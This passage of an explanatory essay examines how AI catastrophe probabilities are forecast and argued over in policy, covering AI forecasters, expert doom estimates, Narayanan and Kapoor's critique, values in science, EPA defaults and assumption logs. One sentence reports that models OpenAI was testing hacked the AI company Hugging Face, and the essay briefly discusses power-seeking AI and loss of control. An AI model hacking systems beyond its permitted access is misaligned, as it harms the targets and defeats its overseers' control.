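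*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses, concludes that nobody has tested claims of parity between AI systems and superforecasters rigorously enough to rule out luck or leakage. Leakage occurs when a model sees information from after the date it is supposed to be forecasting from. In one study, an AI system's Brier score was 0.108, compared with the superforecasters' 0.111, but the difference is tiny and the questions had already resolved when the system answered them.

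Even if parity on ForecastBench is real, it doesn't directly apply to AIRO's four models. None of them is among the systems that FRI named as reaching parity, which came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Many of those were also specialised systems with extra tools. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind such systems, so AIRO's models may soon be as accurate, but FRI selected them for general ability, not forecasting skill.

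AIRO also relies partly on conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that when FRI tested AI models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. FRI is working on a new test. Until the results are available, the estimate that faster progress raises the risk 1.4-fold deserves less trust than the headline forecasts.

ForecastBench differs most from catastrophe forecasting in its subjects and time horizons. It scores predictions about prices, elections and sports results that resolve soon afterwards. It can't score a model's forecast of a catastrophe in 2050, just as seed questions about past ice loss couldn't test the ice-sheet experts' judgements about 2300.

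### Are the models independent of the experts?

The higher estimates from AIRO's models are a weaker reason to raise LEAP's than they would be if the models had reached them independently. The models' training text almost certainly included past surveys, essays about AI risk and arguments between the people who appear on such panels, and the models can find LEAP's latest results through web searches. They have no market price to copy when they answer a question about catastrophe, but they can draw on plenty of published expert estimates.

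The difference between 6% and 2% shows that the models aren't just repeating LEAP's forecast. Their forecasts could still be based on other people's opinions, perhaps with more weight on those who write most about AI catastrophe, who tend to be worried about it. The sources each model lists would help show how much its forecast depended on expert surveys. A stricter test would be to block the models from finding such surveys and check whether their forecasts change, although this wouldn't remove what they had already learned in training.

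The models probably also share errors with each other. If n forecasts are equally reliable and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Four models with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2 independent forecasts. Adding more of the same kind could never raise this above 1.25. Nobody has measured the correlation for catastrophes, but the models come from only two companies and read much of the same material. The formula applies to human experts too, including those on LEAP, many of whom have read the same papers about AI.

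AIRO may prove more useful for smaller harms. It includes forecasts of cumulative damage from AI incidents, cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford points out that people can observe smaller losses and might learn something from them about larger ones. After a few years, FRI could check whether harms at the lower thresholds happened as often as the models predicted. A good record would make the models more credible about disasters of similar size, but a catastrophe that killed 800 million people might happen in a different way from any of the smaller ones.

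## The dispute over using these probabilities in policy

The expert panels and AI forecasters specify an event and a date by which it might happen. In September 2026, the general press paid much more attention to the looser personal estimates of people who build or study AI. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The estimate was his own, not Anthropic's, and he later said the risk from current models was low (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*).

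*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects other people's estimates. The last row of the table comes from *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

| Who | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A "catastrophic outcome" | Not stated |
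| Elon Musk, head of xAI | About 20% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" |

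The press reports mention no model behind any of these figures. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humans losing control of society.

The period a forecast covers can also change as people repeat it. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) shortened Hubinger's decade to less than four years. At a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years is about 4% by mid-2030, and less if the yearly risk rises over time. Even his original 10% over ten years is at least five times the LEAP experts' median for a much milder event by 2050.

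It is hard to find a policy that changed because of these probabilities. On 12 September Amodei called for companies to slow AI development, but President Trump rejected the idea because the United States might lose its lead over China, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*. Lawmakers proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July in response to the hack of the AI company Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing. The bill would let Congress switch off dangerous models.

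### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not act on such probabilities. They reissued the essay in autumn 2026 on their site, AI as Normal Technology. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a tested theory or a good track record.

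An insurer predicts a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always involves judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, forecasters have tried classes such as animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

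A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often larger ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how physicists feared in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would dissipate it, and found that it could not. Nobody has comparable equations for the goals of future AI systems or the behaviour of the companies that build them.

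Without past cases or a theory, the forecaster has to rely on a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores can't show who is good at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

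These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both alike, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. About 1,000 of these would have true probabilities below 1%. Gross exaggeration is easier to detect. If somebody gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and the forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call overestimates of rare events undetectable. But a good record on 300 other rare events might still be little evidence that someone can forecast extinction by AI, which is enough for their argument.

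Critics also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and many forecasters belong to communities that worry about extinction. Critics also think that unsure forecasters will choose the high end of a range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. This last argument is weaker, because the best answer under the scoring rule is the forecaster's probability-weighted average, which is also the right number for an expected-value calculation. For example, a forecaster who is 90% confident that the risk is 0.01% and otherwise thinks it is 5% should report about 0.5%.

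### Inaccurate, unjustified or illegitimate

Critics of these probabilities often treat three different complaints as one: that the numbers are inaccurate, that nobody can justify them, and that a state has no right to coerce people because of them. A guess of 2% might be accurate by luck even though nobody could defend it, and a well-supported forecast can turn out to be wrong. Specialists might also have good grounds for a figure that a government still couldn't explain to the people whose work it restricts.

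Narayanan and Kapoor mainly provide evidence for the second complaint. If nobody has good grounds for choosing 1% over 0.01%, that doesn't show 1% is too high. They discuss only the reasons for overestimates, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

Their third complaint also relies on the premise from political philosophy that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would impose large burdens on particular people and companies because of a speculative risk. They don't object to private organisations using such forecasts, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to grants by a charity such as Open Philanthropy.

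Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of questions that will have clear answers, such as AI's effects on jobs or military spending. Forecasters can build up a relevant track record on these, and the policies at stake are usually less drastic. But the questions still have to measure something useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it gave policymakers very little information. In the preface to the 2026 reissue, they write that they want policymakers to understand that no validated model produced the numbers. They add that they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

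### What the numbers are for, and whose values they contain

Harford asks what people are trying to achieve by exchanging estimates of doom. People sometimes make predictions to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles.

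A government that knew the exact probability of extinction would still not know which safeguards to choose. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends studying the routes to disaster instead. It cites a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, which ruled out nuclear war as a way for AI to cause extinction because there aren't enough warheads. A nuclear war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, but even an accurate probability of extinction would leave out that risk. These criticisms are less persuasive when a government has to divide its money between AI and pandemics, because it then needs some idea of how large each risk is.

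Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the values behind the estimates. In the 2024 version, they say the dominant approach to existential risk combines three positions that few people share. Transhumanists value developing enhanced beings beyond present-day humans. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. Strong longtermists give priority to effects on the distant future. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also criticise a tendency to assume that advanced technology will arrive whatever people decide.

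Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a future in which humanity lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp's criticism is therefore strong when somebody uses an estimate of "existential catastrophe" to win public support. For instance, journalists have repeatedly reported Toby Ord's one in six estimate of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. The criticism is much weaker against Hubinger's figure, which is about everyone dying, or against panels that ask about the death of 10% of humanity. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and want researchers to study its probability separately from its ethics.

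Cremer and Kemp also reach almost the opposite policy conclusion to Narayanan and Kapoor. They complain that Ord considers AI the greatest danger but recommends safety research rather than delaying or stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

### Does ignoring the numbers avoid a guess?

A common reply to the critics is that every decision implies some probability, including a decision to do nothing. The podcaster Liron Shapira, for example, argues in *14-Year-Old Forecaster Challenges My P(Doom)* that nobody can opt out of Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a licensing system for advanced AI would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. It is worth the money if

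probability × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $10 billion

which means a probability above 0.1%. A government that refuses is acting as if the risk were lower, unless it doubts that licences would work or objects to them on other grounds.

This shows that ignoring the estimates isn't neutral, but it doesn't make any of them accurate or justified. It does make the government's task easier, because the government only has to decide whether the risk is above 0.1%.

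Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The figure depends on how you list the possibilities, since treating extinction, a smaller disaster and no disaster as equally likely gives 33%. He adds that nobody is that ignorant, because we know that most technologies don't destroy the world. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that probabilities for one-off events are legitimate in principle, but they object to the quality of the evidence behind the figures and to their use in policy.

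### Does disagreement tell us anything?

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, writes in her book *Prophecy* that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", a line quoted in The Irish Times. Hanania draws a similar conclusion in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* from a survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

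Defenders can answer that wide disagreement is a reason not to be confident in a very low figure. Suppose sceptics put the risk at 0.01% and worried experts put it at 10%. An official who thinks the sceptics are 90% likely to be right should put it at about 1%. To get below 0.1%, she would have to be more than 99% sure that the worried experts were wrong.

This is a good answer to someone who calls the risk negligible, but it relies on the worried experts knowing something relevant. If they are only reporting their fears, the official who includes their estimates in her average learns about the experts rather than about AI. By the same arithmetic, giving a 1% weight to Yampolskiy's 99.99% would add about one percentage point to her estimate.

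Alexander compares citing an expert's probability to citing climatologists' belief in global warming, since both point to arguments that convinced someone knowledgeable. But climatologists mostly agree with each other, and they can test their models against measurements. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most AI insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from, such as biology. Their expertise may be a good reason to trust them about what AI will be able to do, but a weaker reason to trust them about whether it could kill everyone.

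### Precaution across the whole range

Governments don't need an exact probability if the same policy makes sense at every plausible one. A reader of Hanania's article commented that governments should adopt very similar policies whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%. Whether that is true depends on the policy's cost. The figures below are invented and again assume that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion.

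| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing | $1 billion | 5% | 0.02% |
| Licences | $10 billion | 10% | 0.1% |
| Long pause in development | $5 trillion | 50% | 10% |

Testing and licences are worth the money at both 2% and 17%, but the pause is worth it only at 17%. Precaution can therefore justify cheap measures despite the objection that the numbers are unreliable, but not measures as expensive as a long pause.

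Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that suit a range of estimates, but they require each policy to help on balance even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asked why governments shouldn't also make sure their policies would help if the risk were high. The reader also pointed out that if the evidence is too poor to estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

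Defenders of precaution have similar problems. If they count future generations and treat the loss as a thousand times larger, the pause becomes worthwhile at any risk above 0.01%, but only for people who accept that way of counting. Restrictions might also backfire. If a pause is equally likely to halve the risk or to increase it by half, it doesn't reduce the risk on average, and no probability of catastrophe would justify it. The warning from Ord and colleagues about flawed arguments doesn't settle the matter either, because it applies to calculations that put a risk near zero, and nobody has such a calculation for AI.

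Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that a low forecast can also be a poor argument against regulation, because the forecaster may expect governments to regulate. Suppose the risk is 1% with regulation and 10% without, and the forecaster thinks regulation is 90% likely. The overall forecast is then 1.9%, but a government that used it as a reason not to regulate would face a 10% risk.

### Are words any better?

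Alexander's other main argument, which Granger Morgan also made about expert elicitation, is that describing risks in words can hide disagreement. Two readers could both agree with Christiano that there is a "meaningful risk", even if one takes that to mean 1% and the other 30%.

Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's essay, warns that percentages create an "illusion of precision", but accepts them if everyone understands that they express personal confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer a plain statement that some experts consider the risk serious.

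Replacing the number with a word would make this confusion worse, since Khan's listeners could at least see that they disagreed with her. But a number alone can leave nearly as much unclear. Amodei's 10–25% has no date or clear definition, and readers can't tell from his figure or Hubinger's which premises led to it. Numbers show the assumptions behind a forecast only when the forecaster gives the event, the date and the probability of each important step, as Carlsmith did.

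### Who has to justify the risk?

None of these replies fully answers the complaint about legitimacy. A government isn't justified in forcing a company to close just because every choice implies a probability. But Narayanan and Kapoor's premise is contestable. Many political philosophers accept some version of it, while others would allow any law that a fair democratic process produces.

Companies that develop AI may also be imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. Reasonable people can deny that this risk is acceptable, just as they can deny that it is high. Véliz similarly says that the people who bear most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. The physicist Adrian Kent raised the same problem in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), after physicists had assessed whether particle colliders might destroy the Earth. He objected to letting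 scientists chosen by an experiment's leaders decide, by their own standards, how much risk of catastrophe was acceptable.

If both sides have to justify themselves, the lack of an agreed probability isn't automatically a reason to leave companies alone. The case for placing the burden of proof on regulators is stronger when people are certain to lose something from a restriction and the danger is speculative. It gets weaker as evidence of danger accumulates, or when people would lose little from the restriction and it is easy to reverse.

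Cremer and Kemp want the public to help decide which risks are worth taking. Citizens could agree to require testing without agreeing whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.3% or 10%, which would partly answer the complaint about legitimacy. But their decision would be no better informed than the estimates they were given, and a majority could still impose an unjustified burden on a minority.

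## Ways to keep assumptions apart from findings, compared across the cases

Citizens and officials can judge an estimate better if they can see which parts rest on evidence and which on assumptions. The table lists one influential assumption from each case and how easily a reader could have noticed it.

| Case | Disputed premise | How it entered the number | Visible in the headline? | Tested later? |
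|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study (1975) | Safety systems rarely fail together | Judgements inside the fault trees | No | Partly: core melts have been three to five times as frequent as estimated |
| Ice-sheet forecasts (2019) | Antarctic ice could collapse quickly | The upper ends of the experts' ranges | No, though the assumed warming was | Partly: simulations of one glacier made runaway cliff collapse look unlikely this century |
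| Carlsmith's argument (2021) | People would fail to stop AI systems that sought power | One of six probabilities that he multiplied | No, but he published every step | No |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (2022) | Advanced AI could and would kill everyone | Each participant's overall probability | Only as a gap between two groups | No |
| Grants to reduce extinction risk | Future people count as much as living ones | A multiplier on the lives saved | Sometimes | No observation could test it |
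| Epidemics and AI (2025) | AI that does well on tests can help people do laboratory work | Forecasts conditional on test results | Only in the conditional forecasts | Partly: a trial found no clear benefit for novices |
| LEAP panel (2026) | Society could cope with rapid AI progress | Each panelist's overall probability | Only beside the slow and rapid scenarios | Not yet |

In each case, a premise with little direct evidence had a large effect on the result, but readers could replace it only where the forecasters had given it a separate number. The Lewis reviewers could show that the control-rod estimate depended on the choice of average because Rasmussen's team had stated both bounds. A reader who disagrees with Carlsmith about the fifth premise can substitute another probability and multiply again. Readers can't do this with the tournament's estimates of 3% and 0.38% for extinction by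 AI, because each participant gave a single probability that already reflected all of their premises.

Researchers managed to test only premises about parts of a catastrophe, such as how a glacier retreats or whether a novice can grow cells. These tests changed the overall estimates only a little. After the laboratory trial, for example, the median forecast of a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. No experiment can test whether future people count, so an analyst can only report the result with and without them.

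### Can anyone separate them completely?

Some philosophers think that even careful scientists can't keep value judgements out of their findings. Richard Rudner gave the best-known argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before they accepted that their first bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

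His argument can be written as a formula. Let a be the cost of accepting a false hypothesis and r the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting has the lower expected cost when the probability p of the hypothesis satisfies

p > a / (a + r)

The ice-sheet experts forecast a 95% chance that, with 5 °C of warming, the ice sheets will add less than 178 cm to sea level by 2100. If, for an ordinary sea wall, wrongly relying on this limit would be nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the planner needs a probability above 90% and can accept the limit. For a nuclear plant, the ratio might be 999 to 1. Its designers would then need a probability above 99.9%, so they should reject the same limit on the same evidence.

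Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should therefore stop accepting and rejecting hypotheses. In his example, a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The evidence may be good enough for a vet to use the vaccine on a pet monkey but not for a doctor to use it on a child. In that case, declaring the batch either safe or unsafe would be wrong for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. The scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet decide. The ice-sheet team largely did this by publishing percentiles, which the designers of the sea wall and the nuclear plant can each apply to their own decisions.

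Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 95% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 95%, which needs its own value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept that hypothesis either. He seems right about individual experts, since a person can be 95% sure of something without first settling whether 95% is the correct figure. Jeffrey admitted that his view had other problems, such as the fact that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

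The philosopher of science Heather Douglas objects that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she extends Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk", the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, to choices of method, data and interpretation.

Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin, an industrial pollutant, to rats. Pathologists have examined the same slides of rat liver at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. On the third occasion, seven pathologists couldn't agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer, which may expose the public to more of it, while calling every one cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats had received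 dioxin would normally prevent bias, but the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell.

The ice-sheet team faced choices of this kind when it decided which experts to count, and how heavily. With 5 °C of warming, those choices could move the 95th percentile for 2300 from 750 cm to 1,070 cm. A figure that was too low would harm people on the coast, and one that was too high would cost taxpayers money. Douglas would want the team to weigh those consequences when choosing, but the team's stated aim was to represent more of the panel. In her account, values help scientists decide which mistakes to risk but never count as evidence, so scientists may not choose an answer because they would like it to be true.

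One way to extend Jeffrey's reply is to publish the result under every reasonable choice. The ice-sheet team did some of this in its supplementary results, and a pathologist could report borderline growths as a separate category. But ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 versions of the result, and somebody has to decide which ones to show. Some risk analysts still think that estimates should aim only at being correct, and that values should be brought in afterwards, through a formal analysis of the decision. This is a reasonable aim even if nobody fully achieves it. In practice, readers gain most from seeing the few choices that change the result a lot.

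### How US regulators named their assumptions

US agencies faced this problem in the 1970s, when new laws required them to control chemicals that might cause cancer. By the end of the decade, scientists had tested only about 7,000 of the more than five million known substances. They had reported that about 1,500 substances caused cancer in animals, but had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in people. Regulators therefore relied on general assumptions, such as the assumption that a chemical that causes tumours in rats may also cause them in people. In one case, lawyers for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked a hearing officer to accept principles from an earlier hearing as facts that needed no further proof. The officer refused, but the EPA still adopted general principles in its interim cancer guidelines.

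The figures on tested chemicals come from the National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators call the Red Book. A committee of the National Research Council, the academy's working arm, wrote it after complaints that agencies were letting policy goals influence their science. Some critics wanted Congress to give risk assessment to a separate organisation. The committee thought this would delay decisions without adding to knowledge of the chemicals. It wanted agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between estimating the danger (risk assessment) and deciding what to do about it (risk management).

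The committee saw some policy judgments as part of the assessment itself. It wanted agencies to distinguish these "policy judgments embodied in risk assessments" from the political and economic reasons for choosing a regulation. It said that agencies should explain in writing why they chose one inference whenever the science allowed several, and that they should all follow the same guidelines, with room for unusual evidence about a particular chemical. The committee used the term "default option" for an assumption that an agency makes unless it has evidence to the contrary.

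The most important default concerns low doses. Suppose rats given 100 units of a chemical develop 20% more cancers, and a million people are each exposed to 0.01 units. Assume for simplicity that rats and people are equally sensitive.

| | No safe dose (linear) | Safe below 1 unit (threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk for each person | 20% × 0.01 / 100 = 2 in 100,000 | None |
| Extra cancers among a million people | 20 | None |
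| Permitted dose | 0.0005 units, for a risk of one in a million | 0.01 units, with a hundredfold safety margin |

No affordable experiment could show which column is right. At 0.01 units, the linear model predicts one extra cancer in every 50,000 rats. Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats. At that price per rat, a study of 50,000 would cost $750 million, and nobody could distinguish one extra cancer from those that rats develop anyway.

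For cancer, the EPA's default has been the linear model. Scientists had found that a single particle of radiation can damage a cell's DNA in a way that leads to cancer, so they believed no dose was completely safe. Regulators applied the same reasoning to chemicals that damage DNA. Dioxin doesn't seem to damage DNA, but it helps tumours grow once the damage exists. The Dow study found no significant increase in liver tumours at the lowest dose, which supporters of a threshold regard as evidence for one. Critics reply that the study had only 50 female rats at each dose. Even if that dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, there would be about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no extra cancers among 50. Douglas considers both readings plausible. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that assumed a linear effect, including the United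 States.

An agency also needs a rule for when to abandon a default. If the rule is too strict, the agency will ignore good evidence, and if it is too loose, manufacturers will argue that their chemicals are exceptions. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of regulation, the EPA used the linear default for dioxin in 1994, and its Science Advisory Board objected that the agency had ignored a great deal of evidence about how dioxin works. In 2005 the EPA changed its cancer guidelines so that assessors would first analyse all the evidence and use a default only if that left a gap.

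In 2009 another committee reviewed the system in *Science and Decisions*, a National Research Council report. It wanted the EPA to keep its defaults and depart from one only when the evidence for an alternative was clearly superior. It also found that the agency was making some assumptions without stating them. For instance, assessors often left untested chemicals out of the calculation, which had the same effect as assuming they were harmless.

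The committee also questioned the usual practice of assuming a threshold for most harms other than cancer. Even if each person has a threshold, people differ in sensitivity and are already exposed to other chemicals, so a small extra dose may push some of them past it. Suppose the extra dose each person could tolerate were spread evenly between 0 and 100 units across a million people. An extra 0.01 units would then harm 100 of them, and the number harmed would rise in proportion to the extra dose, starting from the smallest dose.

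*Default and Inference Options* proposes separate names for two kinds of assumption that regulators tend to combine. A "default option" would be chosen for policy reasons, such as caution, and an "inference option" because scientists think it likely to be true. The linear model could be either. An official can use it to protect the public without believing it, but someone estimating how many people dioxin has actually harmed has to believe it.

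Models of AI misuse contain similar assumptions, but there is no agreed list. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks, for example, assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve. Both are sensible as cautious defaults, though it's doubtful that either is true. If every company had to use the same named defaults and explain any departure, a regulator could at least compare two companies' totals, even without knowing whether the defaults were true.

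### Conditional forecasts and separate camps

Analysts can also report a separate result for each answer to a disputed question. LEAP did this with its slow and rapid scenarios, and conditional trees do it for several questions in turn. Murray and colleagues want risk models to support conditional claims, for example that there is a 90% chance that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year "if a model scores above X on this benchmark". Anyone can check the score, and readers can see that the damage estimate is a forecast.

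The number of conditional forecasts soon becomes unmanageable as premises are added. Five yes-or-no premises have 32 possible combinations, and few experts would think carefully about all of them. Readers may also forget the condition attached to a forecast. If a panel gave a 5% risk under rapid progress, a reader may remember only the 5% and treat it as the panel's overall view, so the analyst should also say how likely the panel thought rapid progress was.

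When people disagree about many premises at once, reporting each camp separately may be simpler. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics finished with a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe and the concerned participants with 20%. Averaging the two gives about 10%, which describes neither group. Some funders avoid this kind of average by dividing their budgets among worldviews.

Comparing camps of forecasters is most informative when the analyst groups people by what they believe about the disputed premise. The tournament grouped them into experts and superforecasters, but estimates differed far more within each group than the two medians did. In LEAP, forecasts barely differed between professions. It might be more useful to compare people who think governments would stop a dangerous AI after the first serious damage with people who don't. The analyst also has to explain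 how the organisers recruited each camp, because a camp's size may not reflect how common its view is.

### Changing one input at a time

In one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input, keeps the others fixed and recalculates the total. The comparison of Carlsmith's premises with his reviewers' figures used this method.

Sensitivity analysis that changes one input at a time can badly understate the overall uncertainty. Replacing one of Carlsmith's figures at a time with a reviewer's gives totals between 0.01% and 12.2%. The reviewers' own totals, which reflect all their disagreements at once, ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Some inputs, such as an AI's skills at different steps of a cyberattack, also tend to change together, so raising one while holding the others fixed describes an unlikely AI.

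The method can even miss the most important inputs. Suppose an AI company's safeguards and a DNA supplier's customer checks would each be enough to stop every attempt to make a virus. If an analyst removes either one from the model, the risk stays at zero because the other still stops every attempt. Both therefore seem unimportant, even though removing them together would let every attempt through.

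The analyst can find such combinations by changing several inputs at once, but the result still depends on the range allowed for each one. An input will seem to have little effect if the analyst is overconfident about it and tries only a narrow range. Jackson and colleagues warn that when data are scarce, the conclusions of an AI risk model may change greatly across plausible inputs. An official who knows this has reason not to rely on the central estimate.

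### Separate scales for confidence and likelihood

A probability alone doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is, which is why Lohn wants experts to report both. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, has a separate scale for each. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Its likelihood scale gives fixed meanings to ordinary words:

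| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The two scales let the IPCC give a likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 and also mention, with low confidence, the much larger rise that some ice-sheet experts feared. With a single range, the IPCC would have had to leave out that possibility or treat it as equally well supported.

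Readers don't always understand the words as the IPCC intends. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, many people took "very likely" to mean well below 90%. Readers may also mistake low confidence for low probability and ignore a danger that scientists don't understand well.

Using the scale can require the kind of judgement Rudner described. Authors unsure whether a probability is 88% or 92% have to choose between "likely" and "very likely", and may reasonably consider which mistake would do more harm. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

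The likelihood scale is also too coarse for catastrophes. The superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction by AI would count as "exceptionally unlikely", and so would a probability of one in a billion. Forecasters of AI catastrophe would do better to keep the number and borrow only the confidence scale, for example "2%, with low confidence".

Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a body like the IPCC for AI risk, which would compare models from independent teams. They also noted the IPCC's weaknesses. Governments have a say in what it reports, and some prefer cautious estimates. An AI panel would face similar pressure from companies and governments that want AI to look safe.

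### Assumption logs

The Lewis reviewers complained in 1978 that readers of the reactor study couldn't tell measurements from opinions. An assumption log deals with this by listing each premise with its source, the analysts' confidence in it and what would overturn it. Jackson and colleagues recommend tracking assumptions this way because those in an AI model can become outdated within months.

This is how part of a log might look for forecasts of epidemics caused with AI's help. The confidence levels are illustrative.

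| Assumption | Source | Confidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI won't match expert virologists on a written test before 2030 | Most forecasters in the 2025 study | Medium | A test result |
| Few novices can complete the core laboratory tasks with AI's help | Trial of 153 people using mid-2025 models | Medium | A repeat of the trial with newer models |
| An epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill about 1.4 million people on average | Implied by Righetti's figures, which draw on history and expert judgement | Low | Hardly anything short of real epidemics |

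By April 2025, a result from OpenAI's o3 model had overturned the first entry, but a second panel's median forecast later that year didn't reflect it. With an up-to-date log, the organisers would have remembered to tell the new panel about the result and ask whether it mattered.

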